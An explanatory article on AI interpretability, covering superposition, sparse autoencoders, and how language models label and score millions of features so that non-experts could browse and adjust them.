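# Explaining AI model features to end users, and letting them browse and adjust millions of them

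## What a feature is, and what a user needs to know about it

A language model turns text into numbers, does arithmetic on them, and turns the result back into text. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the numbers in the middle represent. Researchers can break these numbers up into *features*, which are patterns that people can often name, such as French text, legal terminology, or a mention of the sea. Models yield thousands to millions of features, depending on their size. A program can also turn a feature up or down, which changes what the model writes. Some designers therefore think features could be the basis for a new kind of interface, in which people with no training in machine learning adjust a model's output much as a photographer adjusts brightness and contrast. Whether that can work depends partly on what a feature is, and features are more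 complicated than their names suggest.

### Activations and latent space

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes a new list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model's designers set the length of this list. According to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), it is 2,048 numbers in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 5,120 in the larger Qwen3.5-27B.

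Two numbers can specify a point on a sheet of paper, and three can specify a point in a room. In the same way, 5,120 numbers specify a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions, which nobody can picture but which follows the same geometry. This space is the layer's latent space, and each input is a point in it. Inputs with similar content tend to be near one another. Moving a point a little way in a well-chosen direction can correspond to a change that people recognise, such as turning a statement into a question.

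*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls these numbers "opaque to a human reader". Early on, researchers tried to interpret them one at a time by looking for whatever made each one large, but the results were mostly disappointing. Each number is computed by a unit called a neuron, and neurons in language models tend to be polysemantic, which means that a single neuron responds to many concepts (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). The best-known example is a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

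### More patterns than dimensions

The usual explanation for this is superposition, the idea that a network stores more patterns than it has neurons by letting them share. A toy case shows how sharing is possible at all. Suppose a model has only two numbers to work with and has to keep track of three patterns: formal tone, mentions of the sea, and French. There are too few numbers for each pattern to have its own. But each can have its own direction, if the three directions sit 120 degrees apart around a circle:

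formal = (1, 0)  sea = (−0.5, 0.87)  French = (−0.5, −0.87)

A text that is formal and nothing else has the activations (1, 0). To measure how much of a pattern is present, we multiply the activations by the pattern's direction, number by number, and add up the results. This gives 1 for formal tone and −0.5 for both the sea and French. If we treat negative results as zero, the reading is exactly 1 for formal tone and 0 for the other two, so three patterns fit into two dimensions.

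Patterns interfere with one another when they occur together. A formal text about the sea has the activations (0.5, 0.87), the sum of two directions. Formal tone and the sea then each read 0.5, so the right two patterns show up, but at half their strength. If all three patterns occur together, the directions cancel to (0, 0) and none of the patterns shows up. Superposition is therefore useful only where patterns are sparse, meaning that any one input contains few of them. Text is sparse in this way because a given sentence touches on very little of what a person could write about. Interference is also much less of a problem in large latent spaces than in two dimensions, because a space of thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles, and such directions barely affect one another.

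The toy case also produces polysemanticity. Its first number is −0.5 both for a text about the sea and for a text in French. Anyone who studied that number alone would find no single meaning in it, although each of the three directions has one.

Polysemanticity is something researchers observe, and superposition is one explanation of it, as the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. In autumn 2026, Cammarata challenged that explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the startup Goodfire. Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic evidence, and that poor architecture and weak tools made InceptionV1 look more tangled than it was. On this view, the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles"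 (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) have one main job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed with measurements on a newer Qwen model. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, and most neurons had either a single function or one that clearly dominated, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

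Not everyone accepts the larger conclusion. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position in between, that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream (the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to) but not in the neurons. If Cammarata is right, future interfaces may show neurons instead of learned features. Someone would still have to describe each neuron, help users find it and predict the effect of changing it, so most of the difficulties for users would remain.

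### The sparse autoencoder

If the meaningful units are directions, a researcher needs a way to find them without knowing in advance what they are. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large set. It has two halves. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, which describes a large set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, they are:

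encoder: f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the list of n activations. The encoder multiplies x by a table of learned weights, W_enc, and adds a list of learned offsets, b_enc. The function σ then sets low results to zero. Its simplest form, ReLU, replaces every negative number with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The result is f(x), a list of M numbers, where M is much larger than n. Each column of W_dec is a direction in latent space. The decoder multiplies each direction by the matching number in f(x), then adds up the results and a further offset to get x̂, an approximation of the original activations.

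Training consists of adjusting the weights and offsets over a great many examples so as to make a penalty, the loss, as small as possible. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the basic version, which in the same notation reads:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the copy. The second adds up the numbers in f(x) and multiplies the total by a constant, λ, so every feature in use adds a penalty. Without that penalty, the network could reproduce its input without separating anything, as Shu and colleagues point out. If λ is too high, the network leaves out information and the copy becomes less accurate.

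In the toy case, suppose the three directions serve as both encoder and decoder weights, the offsets are zero and λ = 0.1. For a purely formal text, f(x) is (1, 0, 0), the copy is perfect, and the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. For a formal text about the sea, f(x) is (0.5, 0.5, 0), the copy is half as long as it should be, and the loss rises to 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.35.

Each column of W_dec is a feature, the matching number in f(x) is its feature activation, and the whole set of columns is the dictionary. Usage varies in the field. Peng and colleagues use "feature" for the number, "concept" for the thing a person can describe in words, and "interpretable feature" only where the number rises and falls with a single concept. McDougall and colleagues avoid "feature" for what their autoencoders learn and write "latents" instead. Such care is justified because the loss rewards accurate copies and short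 sums, and no part of it refers to meaning. Researchers found empirically that the resulting directions often match something a person would recognise. A second language model usually writes the label afterwards, based on texts in which the feature was strong.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, written for a general audience, describes a feature as "a detector that lights up whenever the AI recognizes a specific concept". This is roughly right, but training does not guarantee that a feature responds every time the AI recognizes the concept, or that it responds to only one concept. Peng and colleagues collect examples that show how varied features are. A dictionary trained on speeches in the US Congress contains a feature for the national debt and another for people named Katie or Kathryn. One trained on general text has a feature for the Byzantine Empire that responds in English, French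 and Spanish, and one for things that end in "it".

A dictionary also misses part of the model's computation, and that part has no entry in the catalogue. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the original activations in Qwen3 models with the dictionary's copies, x̂, and measured how well the models still predicted text. Prediction quality varied with the layer replaced, and it was worse for attention outputs, the part of each layer that carries information between tokens, than for the residual stream.

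### What a 0 or a 5 means

A feature activation is the strength of one feature at one place in one input. In a typical example, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a feature with strength 1.34 on the word "deer" in the prompt "One deer".

Nearly all readings are 0. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists a dictionary of 1,048,576 features for the small model Gemma 2 2B. Judging by its configuration, about 107 of them, or roughly one in ten thousand, are active on an average token. A 0 means that the dictionary did not detect the pattern, but what it can miss depends on the type of autoencoder. Gemma Scope 2 uses a variant called JumpReLU, in which each feature has its own threshold and any value below it becomes 0, so a faint trace of the pattern may go unrecorded. Another common variant, TopK, keeps a fixed number of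 the strongest features and sets the rest to 0. If that number is 50, the 51st strongest feature reads 0 however relevant it may be.

A feature value of 5 means that the decoder adds five units of the feature's direction. It is not a score out of ten or a probability. McDougall and colleagues keep every direction at length one during training, so a 5 is a step of length five. Whether that is a large step depends on the layer, because the typical size of activations can differ between layers by several orders of magnitude. In Prism, a project Linus Lee carried out at the software company Notion and published in 2024, setting a feature to 2 was enough to rewrite a sentence about software as one about ships. The number alone is therefore nearly useless to an end user, since the same 5 could be weak in one dictionary and far outside the normal range in another. Comparing it with the feature's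 highest value on a large body of text would at least give it a scale.

### From eight thousand features to millions

In Prism, Lee trained sparse autoencoders on a model that represents a whole sentence as one list of 1,024 numbers, and obtained about 8,000 features. The versions for larger models had more specific features. The smallest version had a general feature for Christian themes and another for institutions such as the Catholic Church, while the largest had separate features for Bible verses with and without their numbers.

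The widest dictionaries for large language models are at least a hundred times bigger. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes one with 16 million features for GPT-4, though the autoencoders OpenAI released to the public were for open-source models. The widest dictionaries in the major public releases have about a million features. Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries of this size for four layers of each of the five Gemma 3 models, and the Gemma 2 dictionary on Neuronpedia is equally wide. The widest in the public suites for Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama have around 128,000 features. Google DeepMind (2025) believes Gemma Scope 2 is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data.

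Totals for a whole release are higher, but they can include the same pattern more than once. Google DeepMind (2024) counted more than 30 million features in the original Gemma Scope, spread over more than 400 autoencoders, each covering one place in the models. McDougall and colleagues found features in different layers that stood for roughly the same concept.

The widest dictionary is not always the best choice. On its *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page, Google recommends 64,000 or 256,000 features for most purposes, not the full million. Researchers disagree about what the extra width adds. Many have held that features split as a dictionary grows, so that several narrower entries replace a single entry from a smaller dictionary. But in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), Garg, Kenny Peng and Jon Kleinberg report that, in two text-embedding models with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features,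 many features of the small dictionaries reappear in all the larger ones, which then add rarer patterns. If this pattern holds more generally, an interface could start users with a short catalogue and let them move to a longer one without having to learn the common entries again.

### Too many dimensions to steer by hand

Lee came to features from interface design. In 2022 he was looking for ways to let people blend two ideas, or drag a sentence across a space of meaning, but such spaces have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and people struggle to navigate more than three or four. A sparse autoencoder replaces a short list of meaningless numbers with an enormously long list of mostly meaningful ones. By 2024 Lee had features with readable names, but in one respect they had made the problem worse, because there were now millions of concepts, perhaps billions, instead of a few hundred dimensions.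 The limit of three or four is a designer's judgement, not an experimental result, but the general point is hard to dispute.

The dictionary's length is more of a problem for some tasks than for others. Someone who wants to know what a model picked up in a particular word has to look at only the hundred or so active features. Changing the text can mean searching the whole dictionary, because the feature the person needs may well be one that is currently at 0.

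Two ideas from the study of human-computer interaction explain why designers still find features attractive. The first is *direct manipulation*, which Ben Shneiderman named in the early 1980s. In a direct manipulation interface, the object of interest stays visible, and people act on it by pointing and dragging instead of typing commands in a special syntax. Their actions are quick, small and reversible, and they see the effect at once. One example is dragging a file to a bin instead of typing a command to delete it. Another would be a formality slider that rewrites the paragraph beside it as the user drags.

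The other idea is *recognition rather than recall*, one of the usability principles that Jakob Nielsen published in 1994. An interface should show people their options so that they don't have to remember them. A text prompt depends on recall, because a writer who wants a paragraph to sound wistful has to think of the word "wistful" or another way to ask for it. A catalogue of features would let the writer come across the quality and recognise it. But people can only recognise what is on display, and reading the labels of a million features at one per second would take about twelve days without sleep.

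### What people want to know, and who they are

A user looking at a feature may want to know what it is. A user with a task in mind wants to know how to find the right feature among the million, and a user about to adjust a feature wants to know what the change will do. Answering one of these questions well doesn't answer the others. When Lee increased the strength of a feature for nautical terms, the sentence gained ships and crews, so the label was accurate. But "This research" also became "Her research", which no one could have predicted from the label.

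Different users need to know different things about features. Researchers use features to study the model itself. For instance, He and colleagues searched for features that were active while a Qwen model was refusing a harmful request, and could test each candidate until they found one that worked. Domain experts, such as social scientists or doctors, know their subject but not the model. Peng and colleagues think features suit these experts well, because features can reveal patterns that nobody had thought to look for, such as what makes readers click on a headline. The same authors concede that simpler methods have often beaten sparse autoencoders in tests where the concept was known from the start. This matters for end users, who have a task such as finishing a letter or fixing a picture and often know what they want.

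Most existing tools serve researchers. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* page sends newcomers to an older, easier demonstration, and *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains the encoder and decoder in pictures, with hardly any mathematics, but both are for people who want to learn about interpretability. Someone who wants to finish a letter doesn't need to know about the encoder, but does need to know that the name on the slider is a guess, made after training, about what a direction in the model represents, and that nobody designed that direction.

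## How a feature gets its written label

Writing labels for a million features by hand would take too long, so researchers usually automate the work. A program collects passages in which a feature activates strongly, a language model (the explainer) describes what they have in common, and a language model (the scorer) tests that description on other passages. A label can also come from matching a feature to data that people have tagged by hand.

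### From passages to a label

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source version of this pipeline and follows one real feature through it. The first step is to run a large body of text through the model and its sparse autoencoder and record where each feature is active. The researchers used 10 million tokens from a public training dataset, cut into stretches of 256. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% per layer were never active in this text, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, only 5% were never active. Whether a feature gets a label therefore depends partly on the text the researchers used.

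The feature in their example was active in fragments such as "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". It was inactive in most of the text, including a fragment about frozen pizzas and snacks.

In the second step, the program passes fragments where the feature is active to the explainer, here Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The full pipeline uses 40 fragments of 32 tokens each, marks the active tokens, and lists their strengths after each fragment. The program prompts the explainer for a concise description of what the fragments share. For this feature the explainer wrote "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", and added that these often indicate "a return, reversal, or shift in position, state, or context".

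That label is accurate but long for the name of a slider, and a person might have written "going back" instead. Paulo and colleagues believe that shorter labels are generally more useful, but none of their scores accounts for length, so nothing in the pipeline selects for labels short enough to fit on a button.

Finally, the scorer receives the label and some new fragments, and predicts whether the feature is active in each, answering 1 for yes and 0 for no. In the example there were five fragments: "We needed to go back", "The term 'regression' was", "game species were driven", a mention of a baritone, and a phrase about students entering. The scorer answered 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The third fragment has little to do with returning, but "directional movement" in the label is broad enough to cover it. A program then checks the answers against the recorded activations. If only the third answer were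 wrong, the label would score four out of five. When Paulo and colleagues compared ways of writing labels, they used 100 active and 100 inactive passages per feature.

Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing labels for a million features at $200. Checking the labels costs roughly thirty times as much. A test of this kind on 100 passages per feature costs $588 for 100,000 features, or about $5,900 for a million. Labeling has become much cheaper. In July 2024, EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of the small model GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. Cost is no longer much of a reason to leave a feature unlabeled. Determining whether a label is good is harder, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure it.

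### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Most of the old cost came from simulation scoring, which Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2. The scorer reads the label and predicts the activation at every token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if they are unrelated. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score, so predictions of 0, 2 and 4 for real activations of 0, 5 and 10 still score 1.

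Because each test was expensive, researchers used few passages and favoured those in which the feature was strong. Such tests overrate labels that are too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that 20 passages contain "stop": six have "don't stop", four have "won't stop", and ten use the word in other contexts. The label "the word stop" picks out all 20. It finds every active passage, so its recall is 100%, but only half of the passages it picks out are active, so its precision is 50%. The label "stop after don't" picks out only the six passages with "don't stop", so its precision is 100% and its recall is 60%. If the test contains little besides the ten active passages, the measured precision of the broad label rises close to 100%.

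Paulo and colleagues therefore treat a label as a yes-or-no test that should separate active passages from inactive ones. The five-fragment test above is their *detection* score. A label can do well on it by identifying the right kind of passage, even if it is wrong about which word matters. In *fuzzing*, the program marks certain words and the scorer judges whether the marks are in the right place. For the feature about returning, marks around "circle back" would be correct and marks around "want to" would not. A label that captures the topic of a passage but not the active words does badly on fuzzing. However, a label that lists the right words without their context can do well, particularly if the words are common, so a label that passes both tests is safer than one that passes only one.

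The labels are decent on average. For the large Gemma 2 9B dictionary, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while labels assigned at random scored 0.51 on both. But a quarter of the labels scored below 0.67 on fuzzing, so anyone who browses a whole dictionary will see many weak labels. Human-written labels may not be much better. Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Llama and Claude scored about as well as a person's, although in EleutherAI's earlier comparison the human labels came from a single researcher and covered only 35 features.

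Fuzzing scores also match human judgement more closely than simulation scores do, and detection scores match it about as well as simulation scores. People rated how well 81 labels described the active words in some 700 passages, and Paulo and colleagues compared the ratings with each automatic score. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. It was only 0.32 for a method that takes even less compute, which compares numerical representations of the label and the passages. However, the raters could see the passages, which made labels much easier to judge than they are for a user who sees only the label.

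Detection and fuzzing can still give a flawed label a high score. Most features are active in less than 0.1% of text, so an inactive passage chosen at random probably doesn't contain the word "stop". The label "The word stop" then separates active from inactive passages almost perfectly. A harder test would use passages that activate similar features. According to Paulo and colleagues, earlier work along these lines showed that many labels can't distinguish a feature from its close neighbours. This is a serious weakness in a catalogue, where a search for "stop" would return those neighbours together.

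### Prism's cheaper score

Lee used a simpler score in Prism. He gave GPT-4 up to 50 of the sentences in which a feature was strongest, along with sentences in which it was inactive. He prompted GPT-4 to find the most specific attribute that all the sentences in the first group shared and those in the second lacked, and then to write a label of four to eight words. In a separate step, GPT-4 estimated what percentage of each group fitted the description. The score is the difference between the two percentages.

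Suppose a label fits 95% of the strong sentences and 10% of the inactive ones. It scores 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. The label "coherent English sentences" might fit 98% of the strong sentences but also 97% of the inactive ones, so it would score only 0.98 − 0.97 = 0.01. Lee added the subtraction because GPT-4 often produced labels like this, usually for features with no obvious meaning.

The score was good enough for Lee to compare whole dictionaries without reading their labels. But it shares the weakness of detection, because the label "the word stop" would fit nearly all the sentences that strongly activate the feature and hardly any random ones. It also ignores sentences in which the feature is only moderately active. And because the prompt asks for one percentage for a whole batch, the result is GPT-4's estimate rather than a count.

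### Clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness

A label can pass one test and fail another, so *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four scores. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which proposes writing labels in a structured language instead of free prose, uses the same four.

*Clarity* measures whether a label is precise enough to write from. A language model writes new passages to fit the label, and a program compares the feature's activation on each of them with its activation on random passages of ordinary text. If p is the proportion of these pairings in which the new passage activates the feature more strongly, then:

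clarity = |2p − 1|

A p of 0.9 gives a clarity of 0.8, and a p of 0.5, which is what chance would produce, gives 0.

*Responsiveness* applies the same formula to existing text. A model rates each passage 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it fits the label. The program discards the doubtful 1s, and p becomes the proportion of pairings in which a passage that fits activates the feature more strongly than one that doesn't. *Purity* uses the same rated passages but is lower when unrelated passages are among those that activate the feature most strongly. The program ranks the passages from strongest activation to weakest. At each passage that fits the label, it calculates the proportion of passages down to that point that fit, and purity is the average of these proportions.

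The two scores can differ widely. Suppose two passages fit a label and 1,000 do not. Ten of the unrelated passages activate the feature more strongly than the two that fit, and the other 990 less strongly. Then p is 0.99 and responsiveness is 0.98. But the fitting passages rank only 11th and 12th, so purity is the average of 1/11 and 2/12, or 0.13. The feature does respond to what the label describes, but it responds more strongly to something else.

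A low clarity score can reveal a label that is too broad, even when responsiveness and purity are high. Puri and colleagues found a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" that was labelled "belt". Its responsiveness and purity were both high, since every passage with the idiom also contains the word. Its clarity was low because passages written about belts did not activate the feature. This type of error is the most likely to mislead someone browsing a catalogue, who would expect a feature about clothing and find one for an idiom about experience.

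*Faithfulness* concerns the model's output. A program sets the feature to several different strengths while the model continues a text, and another model judges how often the continuations contain the concept in the label. If R₀ is the proportion that contain it when the feature is at zero, and R is the highest proportion at any other setting, then:

faithfulness = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀), or 0 if R is below R₀

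A rise from 5% to 24% gives a score of 0.19 / 0.95 = 0.2. The score does not measure whether the continuations still make sense. A feature that suppresses a concept also gets no credit.

Puri and colleagues used these scores to compare the labels on Neuronpedia with labels from their own improved prompts, for two dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B:

| Source of labels | Features in dictionary | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
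|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Better prompts and cleaner data clearly improved the first three scores, but faithfulness hardly changed. The labels described more accurately where a feature is active, but not what it does. This is a problem for labels on sliders, because users need to know what adjusting the feature will do.

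The larger dictionary has worse labels in this comparison, but Paulo and colleagues found that features from larger dictionaries scored higher. This may be partly because a very specific feature is easy to distinguish from random text, which helps on detection and fuzzing, but hard to describe in words, which hurts clarity. That doesn't explain why responsiveness and purity also fell. The two groups also used different models and chose their passages differently, so it is too early to tell designers that larger dictionaries are easier or harder to label.

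The comparison with simulation is clearer. Puri and colleagues examined neuron labels from a system that other researchers had tuned for high simulation scores. The 10% of labels with the highest scores were only slightly better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

All of these numbers depend on the judging model. When Puri and colleagues compared the inexpensive GPT-4o mini with the larger GPT-4o, the two models' ratings agreed on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as unrelated to a label and 79% of those it rated as a clear match. They agreed on only 45% of the partial matches, which is a good reason to discard the scores of 1.

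### Which examples the explainer gets

Many bad labels come from the choice of passages in the second step. If the explainer receives only the passages that activate the feature most strongly, its label may be too narrow. If it receives a sample of everything that activates the feature, it may find no pattern and write a vague label.

Paulo and colleagues give an example of each using one feature, which was strongest in passages about buffers. The explainer used these passages to write a label about things that separate or protect. Given a random sample of the passages where the feature was active, it wrote a wider label that also covered film buffs and Buffy, the television character. The wider label scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, against 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrow one. Judging by the passages, which also include "buffet", "rebuffs" and the goalkeeper Buffon, the feature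 responds to words containing "buff", an obvious pattern that both labels missed.

The outcome was the reverse for a food feature. The strongest passages led to a label about meals and leftovers that scored 0.89 on both tests. The random sample led to a label about words next to prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, little better than chance.

Averaged over many features, the choice of passages matters less than in these cases. The median fuzzing score was 0.73 for labels based on the strongest passages, 0.76 for random samples, and 0.77 for samples spread evenly from weak to strong. Since the best choice varies by feature and labels cost little, it would make sense to write one label of each kind and keep the one that scores highest. Prism used only the strongest sentences, and Lee acknowledged that this could hide a feature's other meanings.

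### Several labels for one feature

Some features have more than one meaning, so no choice of passages will produce one good label for them. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) give each feature five labels. Their PRISM is unrelated to Lee's Prism.

PRISM starts with 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a feature's activations. It converts each passage into numbers that represent its meaning, then groups the passages by meaning into five clusters. The model Gemini 1.5 Pro writes a label for each cluster from the 20 passages that activate the feature most strongly. OpenAI's earlier work had marked one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM gave that neuron labels for quantities and time periods, for personal experiences or opinions, and for the articles "a" and "an".

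To score a label, Kopf and colleagues have a model write passages that fit it, and calculate how often these activate the feature more strongly than ordinary text does. This is the p in the clarity formula, so 0.5 is chance. On neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five labels averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the single labels from OpenAI's method. But PRISM had the advantage of five attempts at each neuron. When Kopf and colleagues shuffled the labels so that neurons received ones written for other neurons, the best of five still reached 0.65. The average across all five of PRISM's unshuffled labels was also 0.65, about the same as for OpenAI's single labels. So the five usually included a good label, but a user couldn't easily tell which one it was.

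PRISM made no measurable difference on sparse autoencoder features. The best of its five labels scored 0.57 on GPT-2 Small, the same as a single label, and 0.54 on Gemma 2, where a single label scored 0.58. This may be because these features have fewer separate meanings to begin with. PRISM always creates five clusters, and the five labels for Gemma 2 tended to be similar. In a very small human check, one author labelled the clusters of six features. The resulting judgements agreed closely with PRISM's on how mixed each feature was. On this evidence, several labels per feature could be worthwhile in future interfaces that show neurons, but there is little reason yet to add them to a dictionary of sparse autoencoder features.

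### Labels based on what a feature does

So far every label has described the text that activates a feature. The low faithfulness scores suggest that this is often the wrong thing to describe, at least for a user who wants to change the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active in sentences about business and competition, but strengthening it makes the model produce words related to war. Together, the activating text and the output suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", so a good label would need to draw on both.

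Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways of finding how a feature affects a model's output. VocabProj uses the table of weights that turns the model's final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A program applies this table to the feature's direction, and the highest and lowest scores show which tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. The explainer writes a label from the top and bottom 50 tokens. TokenChange runs 32 short prompts through the model with and without the feature turned up, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most. Both methods need far less computation than searching millions of tokens for passages that activate the feature.

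Each label then went through two tests. For the input test, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, a judge received three sets of text, one produced by strengthening the feature and two by strengthening other features chosen at random, and had to pick the set that matched the label. Labels from active passages generally did better on the input test and labels from outputs on the output test, often by a wide margin (up to 15 to 30 points). Labels that combined all the evidence usually did best on both tests, and for Gemma 2 they beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points.

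A feature's input and output labels often differ even when both are right. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them by hand for 100 Gemma 2 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different parts of the feature, such as business and war. For another 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for the remaining 13 the two had no clear relation. An interface with room for two lines could show both labels, for example "active in: business competition" and "adds: language of war".

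Some features are hard to explain from the text that activates them. EleutherAI describes one that is active on a jumble of function words and punctuation, but makes the model more likely to write "she", "her" and "herself". Paulo and colleagues found another that makes a model produce words about reputation, although the passages that activate it follow no simple pattern. For such cases, they propose a score that measures how much easier it becomes to guess the label after reading text produced with the feature turned up. Features that did badly on fuzzing tended to do slightly better on this score, so some of the labels that look worst in a catalogue may belong to usable features that are easier to explain by their effect on the model's output.

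Output labels can even help find prompts that activate seemingly inactive features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma 2 features with no recorded activity on Neuronpedia and built prompts from the words that each feature promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream, but only 9% of those from the MLPs. In nearly three quarters of the successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough.

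These methods work only for features that a model's vocabulary can express, and their labels can describe a feature's outputs better but its inputs worse. In a separate comparison by Puri and colleagues, labels taken directly from promoted tokens scored higher on faithfulness than labels from active passages (0.29 against 0.21) but lower on clarity (0.38 against 0.57).

Visual features can be labeled more directly, without a collection of example images. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) use models that combine a vision encoder, which turns an image into activations, with a language model that can describe the image. They give the model a blank white image, add one feature's direction to the encoder's activations, and ask the model what it sees. The answer becomes the label.

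For Google's Gemma 3, combining steering with example images produced better labels than either method alone. To test a label, Ferrando and colleagues generated images from it and calculated how often they activated the feature more strongly than random photographs did, so 0.5 is again chance. Labels from steering alone scored 0.68. Labels from the five images that activated the feature most strongly, with a heatmap showing where it was active, scored 0.79. Adding the feature's direction while the model processed those five images raised the score to 0.84.

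Steering did help with a particular mistake. The images that most strongly activate a feature for branches may all contain a bird, and the explainer then describes the bird instead of the branch. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 features where labels from steering and labels from example images differed most in how well they matched the active part of the picture. For a second model, InternVL3, 125 of the labels based on heatmaps described an animal where steering had described the background. Those 300 were extreme cases, so the figure doesn't show how common the mistake is. Combining the two methods reduced the count only to 117. Hiding the inactive parts of the example images reduced it to 19 with almost no loss in the overall score, so that was the simplest fix for that model.

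Labels from example images also tended to be better when they resembled the label that steering produced for the same feature. A catalogue could therefore mark a label as doubtful when the two differ.

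## Whether a person who reads the label understands the feature

A label can score well when another model tests it and still mislead a person. One way to check a person's understanding is to have them read the label and then predict what activates the feature. They write one phrase that should activate it and another that nearly fits the label but should not activate the feature. A program then runs both phrases through the model. If only the first activates the feature, the person has a rough idea of what does and doesn't activate it.

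The result depends heavily on which near miss the reader writes. Suppose a feature activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but has the broad label "the word stop". A reader might write "please don't stop" and activate the feature by luck. If their near miss is "the car slowed down", the feature will stay inactive, and the reader will seem to understand it. A reader with a better label could write "please stop", which is much closer to the boundary.

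Asking people to write their own phrases is also safer than giving them a choice of answers. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in a common test for image models. In this test, people see some images that activate a feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, then pick which of two new images activates it strongly. The researchers replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the feature, so people should have been right half the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, because they could still rule out an answer by working out what the feature was not about.

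### A structured language for labels

In *Semantic Regexes*, Angie Boggust of MIT and colleagues at MIT and Apple tested written labels with activating phrases and near misses. Half of the labels were in ordinary prose and half in a notation that borrows from regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. The researchers designed the notation by looking through thousands of features on Neuronpedia by hand. They added a component whenever they kept finding a pattern the notation couldn't express, and stopped when it could describe every feature they had examined.

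The notation has three basic units, or primitives (symbol, lexeme and field), and several modifiers that combine or restrict them:

| Component | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol: an exact string | `[:symbol color:]` | "color", as in "a splash of color" |
| Lexeme: any form of a word | `[:lexeme color:]` | "colors", "colored", "coloring" |
| Field: anything in a category | `[:field color:]` | "red", "blue", "orange" |
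| Context: a pattern within one topic | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "a blue state" but not "blue skies" |
| Sequence: one pattern after another | `[:lexeme color:][:field color:]` | "the color blue", "colored yellow" |

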